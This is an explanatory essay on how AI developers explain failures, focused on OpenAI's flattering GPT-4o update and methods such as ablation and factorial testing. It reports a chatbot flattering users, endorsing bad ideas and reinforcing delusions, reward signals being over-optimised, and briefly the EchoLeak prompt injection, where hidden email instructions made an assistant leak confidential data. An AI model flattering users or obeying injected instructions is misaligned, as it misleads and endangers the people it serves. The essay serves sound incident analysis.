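# Single-cause explanations in AI postmortems and whether the fixes are enough

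## What a postmortem is and how a chatbot update is made

A postmortem is a written account of a failure: what happened, why, and what will change. Engineers who run online services have long written them after outages. AI developers now publish them too, when a chatbot starts flattering its users or brings up a political subject that nobody asked about. The developers often name one cause and announce one fix. What would a reader need to know before believing that the failure will not return?

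The main question about a postmortem that names one cause is whether that cause was enough to produce the failure on its own. Several factors can together produce a failure that none of them would produce alone. Removing one will usually stop the behaviour, so the failure looks resolved, but the other factors are still in place and a later change can supply the missing one again. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that surprising behaviour in an AI system is "rarely just one thing", because training data, training goals, the software around the model and the conversation itself all interact. In one of its examples, from April 2026, two training processes compounded each other and left GPT models with an odd fixation on goblins.

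The best objection to this argument is that some failures do have one dominant cause. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began raising an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message). The obvious first repair is to remove the instruction, and a long list of contributing factors would add little to that. One fix can also be enough when there are several causes. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Belfer Center study that prefers "contributing factors" to root causes, concedes that correcting any single factor may sometimes have prevented the bad outcome. The remaining dispute is over how far a fix that works now protects against similar failures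 later.

### What a postmortem contains

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its root cause or causes, and follow-up actions to stop it recurring. Teams decide beforehand which events require one, such as a loss of data or a rollback (replacing a released version with an earlier one). Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough.

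Google's *Example Postmortem* describes a 66-minute outage of an invented search service for Shakespeare's works, after the discovery of a new sonnet. It lists the root causes as a combination of exceptionally heavy traffic and a bug that leaked a computing resource whenever somebody searched for a word missing from the index. The sonnet contained such a word, and many people searched for it. On an ordinary day the leak was too rare for anyone to notice. Besides fixing the leak, the nine action items include a way to shed excess load, a drill for cascading failures and tests for queries that crash a server. Each item has an owner and a status, and three are done. A minute-by-minute timeline follows.

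The template has a separate line for the trigger, the event that set off the failure. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, lists the eight most common triggers. Among these, new software releases account for 37% and configuration changes for 31%. Undoing the last change is therefore a sensible first move. Engineers learn from it when the trouble started, but not why the system was vulnerable to that change. A developer that blames "the update" for a chatbot's behaviour has named only a trigger.

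### What "blameless" means

Investigating failures without assigning blame is older than online services. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. It is now a rule in civil aviation, where *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation standards of the UN aviation agency ICAO, makes preventing further accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability.

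Writers of a blameless postmortem assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, defends this approach on practical grounds: people who expect punishment leave out the details that explain the failure, so it happens again. Engineers at Etsy, an online marketplace, still answer for their part in an accident by setting out what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and by helping to design the remedy. A blameless report on a chatbot can therefore record that a manager launched it despite testers' doubts, along with what made launching seem reasonable at the time.

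Aviation has a further safeguard that a company's own postmortem lacks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires the investigating authority to be independent of any party whose interests could conflict with its task, and forbids it to take instructions from anyone. When an AI developer writes a postmortem, the organisation investigating the model also trained it, approved its release and sells access to it. Its account may be accurate, but readers have more reason to ask what they could check for themselves.

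### Causes, factors and repairs

A *root cause* is the factor a report names as the origin of a failure, whose removal should prevent a repeat. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, ties root causes to correctable failures in a system and says that an employer who addresses them may prevent the same or a similar incident. Which factor a report names depends on where the investigators stop. *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021) describes NASA's method, in which investigators keep asking "why" until they reach organisational factors, a problem NASA and its contractors cannot correct, a condition that is not abnormal, or the end of their data. Two of these stopping points, the uncorrectable problem and the end of the data, depend on what people can fix or find out rather than on what caused the accident.

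A *contributing factor* is anything that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, without being sufficient alone. The international airline pilots' federation wants this term to replace "causes" in accident reports. IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) complains that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only text that journalists read. Australia's transport investigators already avoid the word. Under the test in ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. Factors that fail the test but still matter for safety go under a separate heading, "other factors that increased risk", often only because there was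 too little evidence to decide. An AI developer could use the same heading for suspected factors that nobody has ruled out yet.

Investigators who look for contributing factors find many. Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, counted 180 causes across eight mishaps, with 8 to 34 for each. Such totals depend partly on how finely investigators divide the causes, and they don't show which cause mattered most. The same study quotes the former astronaut James Bagian, who called root cause "a bad term" but allowed that an event might have one principal cause among many. This middle position is reasonable, and it leaves room for a report that puts one factor first.

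A *joint cause* is a set of factors that produce a failure together when none of them would do so alone. NASA's investigators use the term "minimal cut set" for a minimal set of events and conditions that is necessary and sufficient for an effect, so that taking any one away should prevent it. In the Shakespeare outage, heavy traffic (T) and the leak (L) form such a set, and plugging the leak breaks it. Now suppose that heavy traffic together with some other bug (M) would also bring the service down. The full condition for an outage is then:

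(T and L) or (T and M)

Removing L leaves the second route open, so the service can go down again even though the engineers correctly diagnosed and repaired the first outage.

*Remediation* is everything people do after a failure to repair it and prevent its return. *Cause analysis and corrective action*, from the American standards body ANSI, distinguishes a correction, which eliminates a detected fault, from a corrective action, which addresses its cause. Rolling back a chatbot is a correction, while changing how the developer trains or tests the next one is a corrective action. *Recurrence* is the return of the same kind of failure, by the same route or another. Developers who promise no recurrence should state how broadly they define "the same kind", since "this model will stop flattering people" is a much smaller promise than "our models will stop flattering people".

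### How developers build an update

A fault can enter a chatbot at any of several stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem on an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, describes the sequence of stages the company used that spring.

Engineers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next fragment of text from a very large amount of writing. Problems caused by gaps and misleading patterns in the data enter at this stage. CSET gives the example of a system for reading chest X-rays that learned to predict disease from the hospitals' watermarks. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the network further on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The model can pick up bad habits that recur in these examples.

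The developer then adjusts the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them with several reward signals (scores for qualities the developer wants), and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights both shape the model's behaviour.

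OpenAI gives no formula. The simplest one would be a weighted sum, and some invented numbers show why the weights matter. Let a quality signal score an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, and let a user-approval signal score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries weight *w* and quality carries 1 − *w*, then:

- the honest reply earns 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- the flattering reply earns 0.5 + 0.4*w*

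The two are equal when *w* is about 0.43. Below that, training favours honesty, and above it, flattery.

The next stage is the merge, since OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into a single updated model. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that in effect adds 0.15. Either change alone raises *w* to 0.35, and the honest reply still wins, but both together raise it to 0.5, and the flattering reply wins. Each team's test of its own change gave a true result, but only a test of the merged model could have revealed the fault.

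Developers can change the system prompt quickly because it needs no retraining. This makes it easy to introduce a fault there, as happened at xAI. It also makes it easy to cover up a fault, because a new instruction can suppress a bad behavior without removing the tendency from the network.

### Where testers can catch a fault

Engineers first run offline evaluations, which test the candidate model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model, but the evaluations can reveal only problems that someone thought to test for.

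Expert testers talk with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and may notice a problem that no test covers. Their judgements are qualitative, with no metric behind them, so they are easy to overrule. By contrast, a bad result on a safety evaluation could block a launch in 2025. These evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods confidently), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

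Next, a small number of users get the new version in an A/B test. The developer looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. If training has already rewarded the model for winning users' approval, this test is not an independent check, because it also measures approval, and a model that has learned to please users will pass it.

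After release, far more people use the model, for purposes the testers may not have imagined. OpenAI accepts that it will discover some subtle problems only then. It can still roll back the update, but the failure will already have reached the public.

### What an outsider needs to test the explanation

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers, but parts of it apply to AI systems in general. They sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, which come from training and design; contextual factors, such as a vague task or a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, meaning visible slips in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. To tell which were at work, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Applied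 to the explanations a chatbot's developer might offer, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward signal shifted the behaviour | Change logs for training data, feedback and methods; versions trained with and without the signal | The developer |
| Changes that passed separate tests clashed after the merge | Test results for each change and for the merged model | The developer |
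| A bad edit to the system prompt | Both prompts; logs of replies; the same model version to rerun | The developer, unless it publishes its prompts |
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page | The text itself; logs of what the model read and did; details of the filters | Partly the victim, otherwise the developer |
| The rollback restored the old behaviour | The same questions, put to both versions | Anyone who can still use both versions |

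An outsider can thus often confirm that a repair changed the behaviour, and seldom why the behaviour arose.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures need different fixes. To judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, they write, investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change records for its defences. They would also have to interpret the traces carefully, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

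Public databases of AI incidents cannot supply this material because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers have it, but they mostly don't publish their methods for analysing it, no outsiders validate the analysis, and developers have little incentive to share what they find. Governments can compel disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, although such schemes were only starting to emerge when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025.

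Developers also keep evidence for only a limited time. Anthropic at that time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation requires, and maintain a change log for every new model version. The change log is the first thing to ask for when a developer attributes a problem to training, because it shows what else changed at the same time as the named cause.

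## How OpenAI explained the flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also praised the clarity of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions.

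By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong with the update. Late that night its engineers changed the system prompt, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a much longer one on Friday 2 May. Staff and journalists offered their own. These explanations overlap but imply different fixes.

### The system prompt

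The first explanation was the system prompt. On the Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had found an "antidote". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) then compared the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the model. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

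In an update to the same note, Willison reports that OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Even if the new prompt worked as well as McLaughlin thought, that was poor evidence that the old wording had caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter can also suppress flattery that comes from training.

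OpenAI's correction doesn't quite rule out the system prompt, though. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that both the trained model and the system prompt changed. An old instruction to match the user's tone might do little harm with one version of a model and more with the next, so the phrase could still have contributed to the flattery without being the cause.

If the prompt alone had caused the problem, rewriting it would be enough, which takes one night and leaves training unchanged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a further risk to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, saying that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn only to avoid flattery that people would notice. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question session that prompts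 were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.

### Too much short-term feedback

OpenAI's first official account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed training. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation is plausible because a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it, and people may like praise for a bad business plan at first but not after they lose money on it.

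OpenAI's diagnosis covered only feedback. The company promised a matching fix, which was to change how it collects and uses feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised changes to training and system prompts, more guardrails, wider user testing and more evaluations, so its fixes were broader than its diagnosis. The diagnosis gave no reason to examine any other part of the update, or to ask what had kept flattery under control before.

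OpenAI's wording also leaves it unclear whether the mistake was giving too much weight to an old signal or adding a new one. In the first post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something it used routinely in shaping its models. In the second, it said the April update had introduced an additional reward signal based on those ratings. Perhaps engineers had previously used the ratings in some other way. The distinction matters because an engineer would undo the two mistakes differently.

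Jang's remarks on Reddit broadly supported the first post, but sources disagree about the context of one of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, presents Jang's statement that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" as a comment on how the company used feedback. VentureBeat reports the same words as a comment on earlier work on hallucinations, which had left models hedging compulsively. If the *Tech Brief* has the context right, the remedy would be to interpret feedback more carefully, for instance by separating deserved encouragement from uncritical agreement, but users' approval would remain a target of training.

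### Several changes at once

In its second post, OpenAI replaced the single mistake with a combination. The update contained changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data, "among others" that the company did not name. Its explanation has four steps:

1. Before the update, a primary reward signal was holding sycophancy in check.
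2. Engineers prepared several changes, and each looked beneficial on its own.
3. In combination, the changes weakened the primary signal's influence on training.
4. One of the changes, the new signal based on thumbs ratings, sometimes favoured agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift.

Weakening a safeguard produces flattery only if something else rewards flattery. An example with invented numbers shows how the two can combine. As in the earlier example of a weighted sum, suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the primary signal and loses to it by 0.4 on user approval. Suppose also that the two replies tie on a third signal, for up-to-date information. If the primary signal has weight *p* and approval has weight *a*, the honest reply leads by 0.3*p* − 0.4*a*. Each change below takes its weight from the primary signal.

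| Version | Primary signal | User approval | Up-to-date information | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.09 |
| More weight on approval | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.02 |
| New signal for up-to-date information | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.03 |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

Again, flattery comes out ahead only when both changes are made. Here, though, the signal for up-to-date information contributes only by taking weight away from the signal that counteracted flattery. An engineer looking for the change that rewards flattery would find the change to approval and might stop there, although undoing the other change would have fixed this model just as well.

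It is unclear whether anything like this happened inside GPT-4o. OpenAI did not explain how changes to memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, and neither has to involve one. OpenAI was especially cautious about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The rest of the account is tentative too. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It "believed" that the changes had weakened the primary signal, and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the result. This caution was reasonable for a company writing four days after it began the rollback. OpenAI was offering a hypothesis about a joint cause, so anyone who cites the post as proof that several factors produced the failure is claiming more than OpenAI did.

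Lambert, who writes about this kind of training, interprets the same evidence with more emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which of the two a user would click, then used its predictions as a reward. That reward would probably have been easy to over-optimise, meaning that training finds replies that score well without being good. Lambert argues that when training combines several rewards, it optimises whichever is simplest. That is a strong generalisation, but if it holds here, the thumbs signal could have had far more influence than its assigned weight suggests, and lowering the weight a little might not be enough.

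The joint account implies a wider repair than the first post did. Developers would have to test the merged model for sycophancy, as OpenAI promised to do, and check that the primary signal still has enough influence whenever they add another. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* warns more generally that new signals can upset an existing balance and undo old fixes. It also notes that OpenAI did not commit to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessment. A test for sycophancy may catch the next flattering model before release, but it would not remove the incentive that helped to produce the flattery.

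### "The culprit"

Seven months later, a New York Times investigation again attributed the update's flattery to a single cause. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that teams met in an improvised war room on Monday 28 April to examine what had gone into the update, which staff called HH. The teams found that "the culprit" was the excessive weight they had given in training to exchanges that users liked.

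The people in that room had access to evidence that outsiders lack, so the report deserves weight. But "culprit" is the reporters' word, and they don't attribute the finding to a named employee or explain how the teams isolated the cause. The date of the finding is also uncertain. The article appeared after both official posts, but if the teams reached their conclusion on the Monday, they did so before either post, and the second post may have revised it.

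The two accounts may also be compatible. Giving too much weight to users' approval could have been the largest of several causes, with the others making its effect large enough to matter. Under the newspaper's account, the obvious fix is to give liked exchanges less weight. This might well have stopped the flattery in HH, but it would leave the changes to memory and data in place, and other additions could still weaken the safeguard again.

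Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post on X that Fortune quotes that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic. His remark is hard to reconcile with any explanation confined to HH. If an earlier update had already made the model more sycophantic, the late April changes cannot account for all of the problem.

### How later accounts lost the combination

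Several writers who covered the update after 2 May mentioned the thumbs ratings but left out the other changes. Four days after the second post, Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the problem "seemed to stem from" the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, quotes OpenAI's sentence about what weakened the primary signal but changes its subject from "these changes" to "this change," meaning the new reward signal.

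The Georgetown Law brief quotes OpenAI on the thumbs signal and then on "these changes", but omits the other changes OpenAI listed, such as memory and fresher data. A reader would naturally take "these changes" to mean the thumbs signal alone. The brief also repeats McLaughlin's remark about the system message without OpenAI's later correction. When it discusses sycophancy in general, though, it says that no single feature switches the behavior on or off, and describes it as a product of interacting components.

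*M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving models, states that "the causal mechanism" was a miscalibrated feedback loop that over-weighted immediate user satisfaction. The case report leaves out OpenAI's caution and its explanation that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. It lists OpenAI's communications of April 2025 as its source, which would explain why the combined explanation is missing, since the company did not publish it until May.

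OpenAI also shortened the story in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that an earlier update had made the model too agreeable, and that it had "rolled it back, changed how we use feedback", and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. This summary isn't false, but a reader who saw only the August post would conclude that feedback had been the problem and that OpenAI had dealt with it.

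The second post made this simplification easy. OpenAI described only one change in any detail, the thumbs signal, and introduced it with "for example". It is also the easiest change to understand, since everybody can see why people might reward a chatbot for praising them. Some writers still described a combination of causes. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported that several training adjustments together caused the problem. Willison (2025), who likened the second post to a good outage postmortem, noted that memory might be part of the problem but was not definitively its cause.

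### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI left out details that would have made it much easier to choose between these accounts. It did not give the weights of its reward signals before or after the update, describe what the primary reward signal measured, list all the changes, or estimate how much each one contributed. It also published no results from an *ablation*, in which engineers remove one component at a time and measure what changes. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found only high-level summaries of the fixes, without technical details, and found no independent verification arranged by the company.

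Some of the relevant evidence may exist, because engineers had built many candidate versions of the April update with slightly different recipes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If some of those candidates lacked the thumbs signal or the memory changes, OpenAI could compare how much each one flattered users. The comparison would be imperfect, because the candidates probably differed in several ways at once, but it would be better evidence than any in the public accounts.

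Researchers at Meta have since measured some of these influences separately in other models. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. In three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies, people chose the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

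This weakens the claim that people's ratings inevitably teach a model to flatter, but it does not rule out OpenAI's thumbs signal as a cause. The collections record choices between replies, whereas a thumbs rating concerns a single reply, and training can amplify a small bias. Lambert cites researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

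Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. ChatGPT's memory also gives a model information about the user, so the result is a reason to investigate memory's role in the update, which most retellings left out. The result is also relevant to the "more personalization features" that OpenAI offered in April as part of its remedy. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality differs from giving the chatbot their profile, but a developer that does both should test whether the profile brings the flattery back.

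## Telling one cause from several acting together

The obvious way to find out which change made GPT-4o flatter its users is to remove the changes one at a time and see which removal stops the flattery. This is a good method, but it can give a clear answer that is misleading.

### The but-for test

An investigator applying the *but-for test* asks whether the failure would still have happened without one factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test in English-speaking courts for whether an act in fact caused a harm. Lawyers like it because it picks out the acts that made a difference.

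An engineer can often test whether a change caused a problem by removing it from the model and running the same prompts again, whereas a court has to imagine what would have happened without the defendant's act. The engineer's comparison is less reliable if anything else differs between the runs. A full rollback removes every change at once, so it can show that something in the update mattered but not which changes did. Chatbots also give different replies to the same prompt, so the engineer needs many prompts and repeated runs before treating a small difference as real.

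### An update that passes every separate test

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose engineers can measure a chatbot's pressure towards flattery. Users start to complain when it reaches 10, which counts as a failure. The old version has a pressure of 4. An update makes three changes that resemble those in OpenAI's account of a combined cause. A new use of feedback adds 3, memory adds 2 and fresh data adds 2. The last column shows what would happen if users complained at 8 instead.

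| Changes included | Pressure | Fails at 10? | Fails at 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No | No |
| Feedback | 7 | No | No |
| Memory | 6 | No | No |
| Fresh data | 6 | No | No |
| Feedback and memory | 9 | No | Yes |
| Feedback and fresh data | 9 | No | Yes |
| Memory and fresh data | 8 | No | Yes |
| All three | 11 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, where the threshold is 10, the model passes when each team tests its own change and when a more careful developer tests every pair of changes. It fails only when the complete update is tested.

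After the launch, engineers remove the feedback change. The pressure falls to 8, the complaints stop, and the engineers name feedback as the root cause in the postmortem. This is correct by the but-for test. But if they had removed the memory change first, the pressure would have fallen to 9, the complaints would also have stopped, and they would have had equally good evidence for blaming memory. The root cause named in a postmortem may therefore depend on which change the engineers happened to remove first.

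Suppose the developer later adds a feature worth 3 points. The pressure goes from 8 back to 11 and the flattery returns, even though the feedback change is still gone. The first diagnosis wasn't mistaken, but the engineers didn't notice, or didn't report, that the repaired model was only 2 points from failing. Removing the feedback change was still the best of the three single repairs, since removing either of the others would have left a margin of 1 point.

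The example also shows why engineers should record a score as well as a pass or a fail. They could have learned from the scores on the three separate tests that the changes add 3, 2 and 2, and predicted a total of 11 before merging anything. That prediction works here because the effects add together, but the effects of real changes to a model may not.

### When no single removal helps

With the threshold at 8, the same update gives the opposite result. Removing feedback leaves 8, and removing memory or fresh data leaves 9, so the model still fails each time. An engineer who relies on the but-for test will clear all three changes, even though together they account for the whole rise from 4 to 11. If a full rollback fixes the problem but no single removal does, that suggests several changes are acting together.

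The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "mixed" cases, in which any two of three factors are enough to cause the harm, so none of them is necessary. It reports that courts still hold the people responsible liable. Courts do the same when two people each do something that would have caused the harm alone, since otherwise each could avoid liability by blaming the other.

Engineers can catch more of these cases by testing in both directions. As well as taking a change out of the new version, they can put that change alone into the old one:

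| Old version plus this change | New version minus this change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change is enough by itself, and nothing else in the update is |
| Passes | Passes | The change produced the failure jointly with others |
| Fails | Fails | The change is enough by itself, but the rest of the update is too |
| Passes | Fails | The change is irrelevant, or it belongs to one of several combinations that are each enough |

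To defend a single-cause explanation, a developer should try to show the result in the first row. In the invented example, feedback would produce this result at a threshold of 10 if it added 6 instead of 3. The old version with feedback would then reach 10, while the update without feedback would reach only 8. Many postmortems offer evidence from the second column alone, which can't distinguish a sufficient cause from one that is only part of a joint cause. The last row is the hardest to interpret, because only tests of further combinations can distinguish a harmless change from a redundant one.

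### What it costs to test combinations

An update with *k* changes has 2 to the power *k* possible versions, because each change can be included or left out. Three changes give 8 versions and ten give 1,024. Testing them all is practical when the changes are lines in a system prompt, since the model needs no retraining. It's rarely practical when each version requires its own training run, and engineers may have to repeat runs because training the same recipe twice can produce somewhat different models.

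Statisticians call a test of every combination a *full factorial design*. Its advantage is that it measures interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. For feedback and memory, with no fresh data, the calculation is:

both − feedback only − memory only + neither = 9 − 7 − 6 + 4 = 0

A result of zero means that the two effects just add. If the version with both changes had scored 12, the result would have been 3, an extra effect that testing each change alone could not have revealed. The three changes in the example don't interact in their effect on pressure, but they do act together in producing complaints, because complaints begin only when pressure reaches a threshold. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the changes "interacted" and both be right, so anyone who uses the word in a postmortem should specify the measurement.

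An ablation needs far fewer versions. For ten changes it takes 11: the complete version and ten that each lack one change. The result shows how much each change matters when all the others are present, which helps in planning an immediate repair. It doesn't show what the change would do alone or in a later model, and a pass-or-fail ablation misses every change that has a backup. Removing each pair as well would take another 45 versions, for a total of 56, and would expose the backups in the threshold-of-8 example.

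A *fractional factorial design* is a compromise in which engineers test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. With three changes they could test just four versions: each change alone, and all three together. They would estimate the effect of feedback by averaging the two versions that have it and subtracting the average of the two that lack it:

(7 + 11)/2 − (6 + 6)/2 = 3

That answer is right, but the calculation would go wrong if memory and fresh data reinforced each other and added an extra 4 when both were present. The complete version would then score 15, and the same calculation would give feedback an effect of 5, although its actual effect is still 3. The engineers would have mistaken an interaction between the other two changes for a stronger effect of feedback. Designs of this kind work well when interactions are small, but investigators are often trying to find out whether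 they are.

Even a full factorial design tests only the factors the engineers listed. In the example, nobody tested the baseline of 4. If the old model had started at 2, the complete update would have reached only 9 and nobody would have complained. The results also depend on the prompts, since short questions may not reveal flattery that builds up over long conversations.

### What people mean by "the cause"

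Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains what an investigator usually claims when naming one cause among many. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough to start the fire, and that other sets could also have started one.

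Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition of a result if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for that result, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For the fire, A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y is every other way the fire could have started.

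This fits the chatbot once the later feature is taken into account. Call the feedback change F, memory M, fresh data D and the new feature N. At a threshold of 10, the chatbot fails if:

(F and M and D) or (N and M and D) or (F and N)

Feedback is an INUS condition. Removing it blocks two of the three routes, and the flattery came back by the third. The formula also shows a danger that the original incident did not. A developer that kept feedback but removed both memory and fresh data would still fail after adding the new feature, N, because feedback and N together reach 10.

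People would not always call an INUS condition the cause of a particular event. For "A caused P", Mackie's basic account also requires that no other sufficient set was present at the time. Feedback does not meet that requirement at the threshold of 8, because memory and fresh data were enough without it. It makes sense to remove feedback along with something else, but it would be odd to call it *the* cause.

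Mackie also explains why two competent investigators can name different causes for the same failure. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question means why some people fall ill and others don't, but not if it means why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. Mackie calls the background that someone takes for granted in asking a question the *causal field*. An engineer who asks why the new version flatters more than the old one takes the baseline of 4 for granted, while one who asks why chatbots flatter people at all has to explain that baseline.

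Mackie's theory has its critics. *Reductive INUS theory* examines a recent descendant of it and gives an example in which the pattern of which factors occur together fits more than one causal structure. This gives investigators a reason to prefer an experiment to a timeline. A log may show that complaints rose whenever certain changes were live together, but removing one of those changes is a better way to find out its effect.

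### The case against "the root cause"

Many safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributes several disasters to a large number of factors, each "necessary but singly insufficient". Reason (2000), in *Human error*, illustrates how such factors combine by comparing a system's defences, such as alarms, trained staff and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. Usually a later slice stops whatever gets through an earlier one, and harm occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

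Some holes in a system's defences are *active failures*, unsafe acts by the people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Other holes come from *latent conditions*, weaknesses created by earlier decisions about things such as design, staffing or equipment, which may lie dormant for years. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. People can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, but the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

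Richard Cook, a physician, argues against root causes in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He reasons that complex systems have many layers of defence, which block most single faults, so a serious accident needs several faults at once, each insufficient alone. He concludes that such an accident has no isolated cause, and that naming one is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to software outages.

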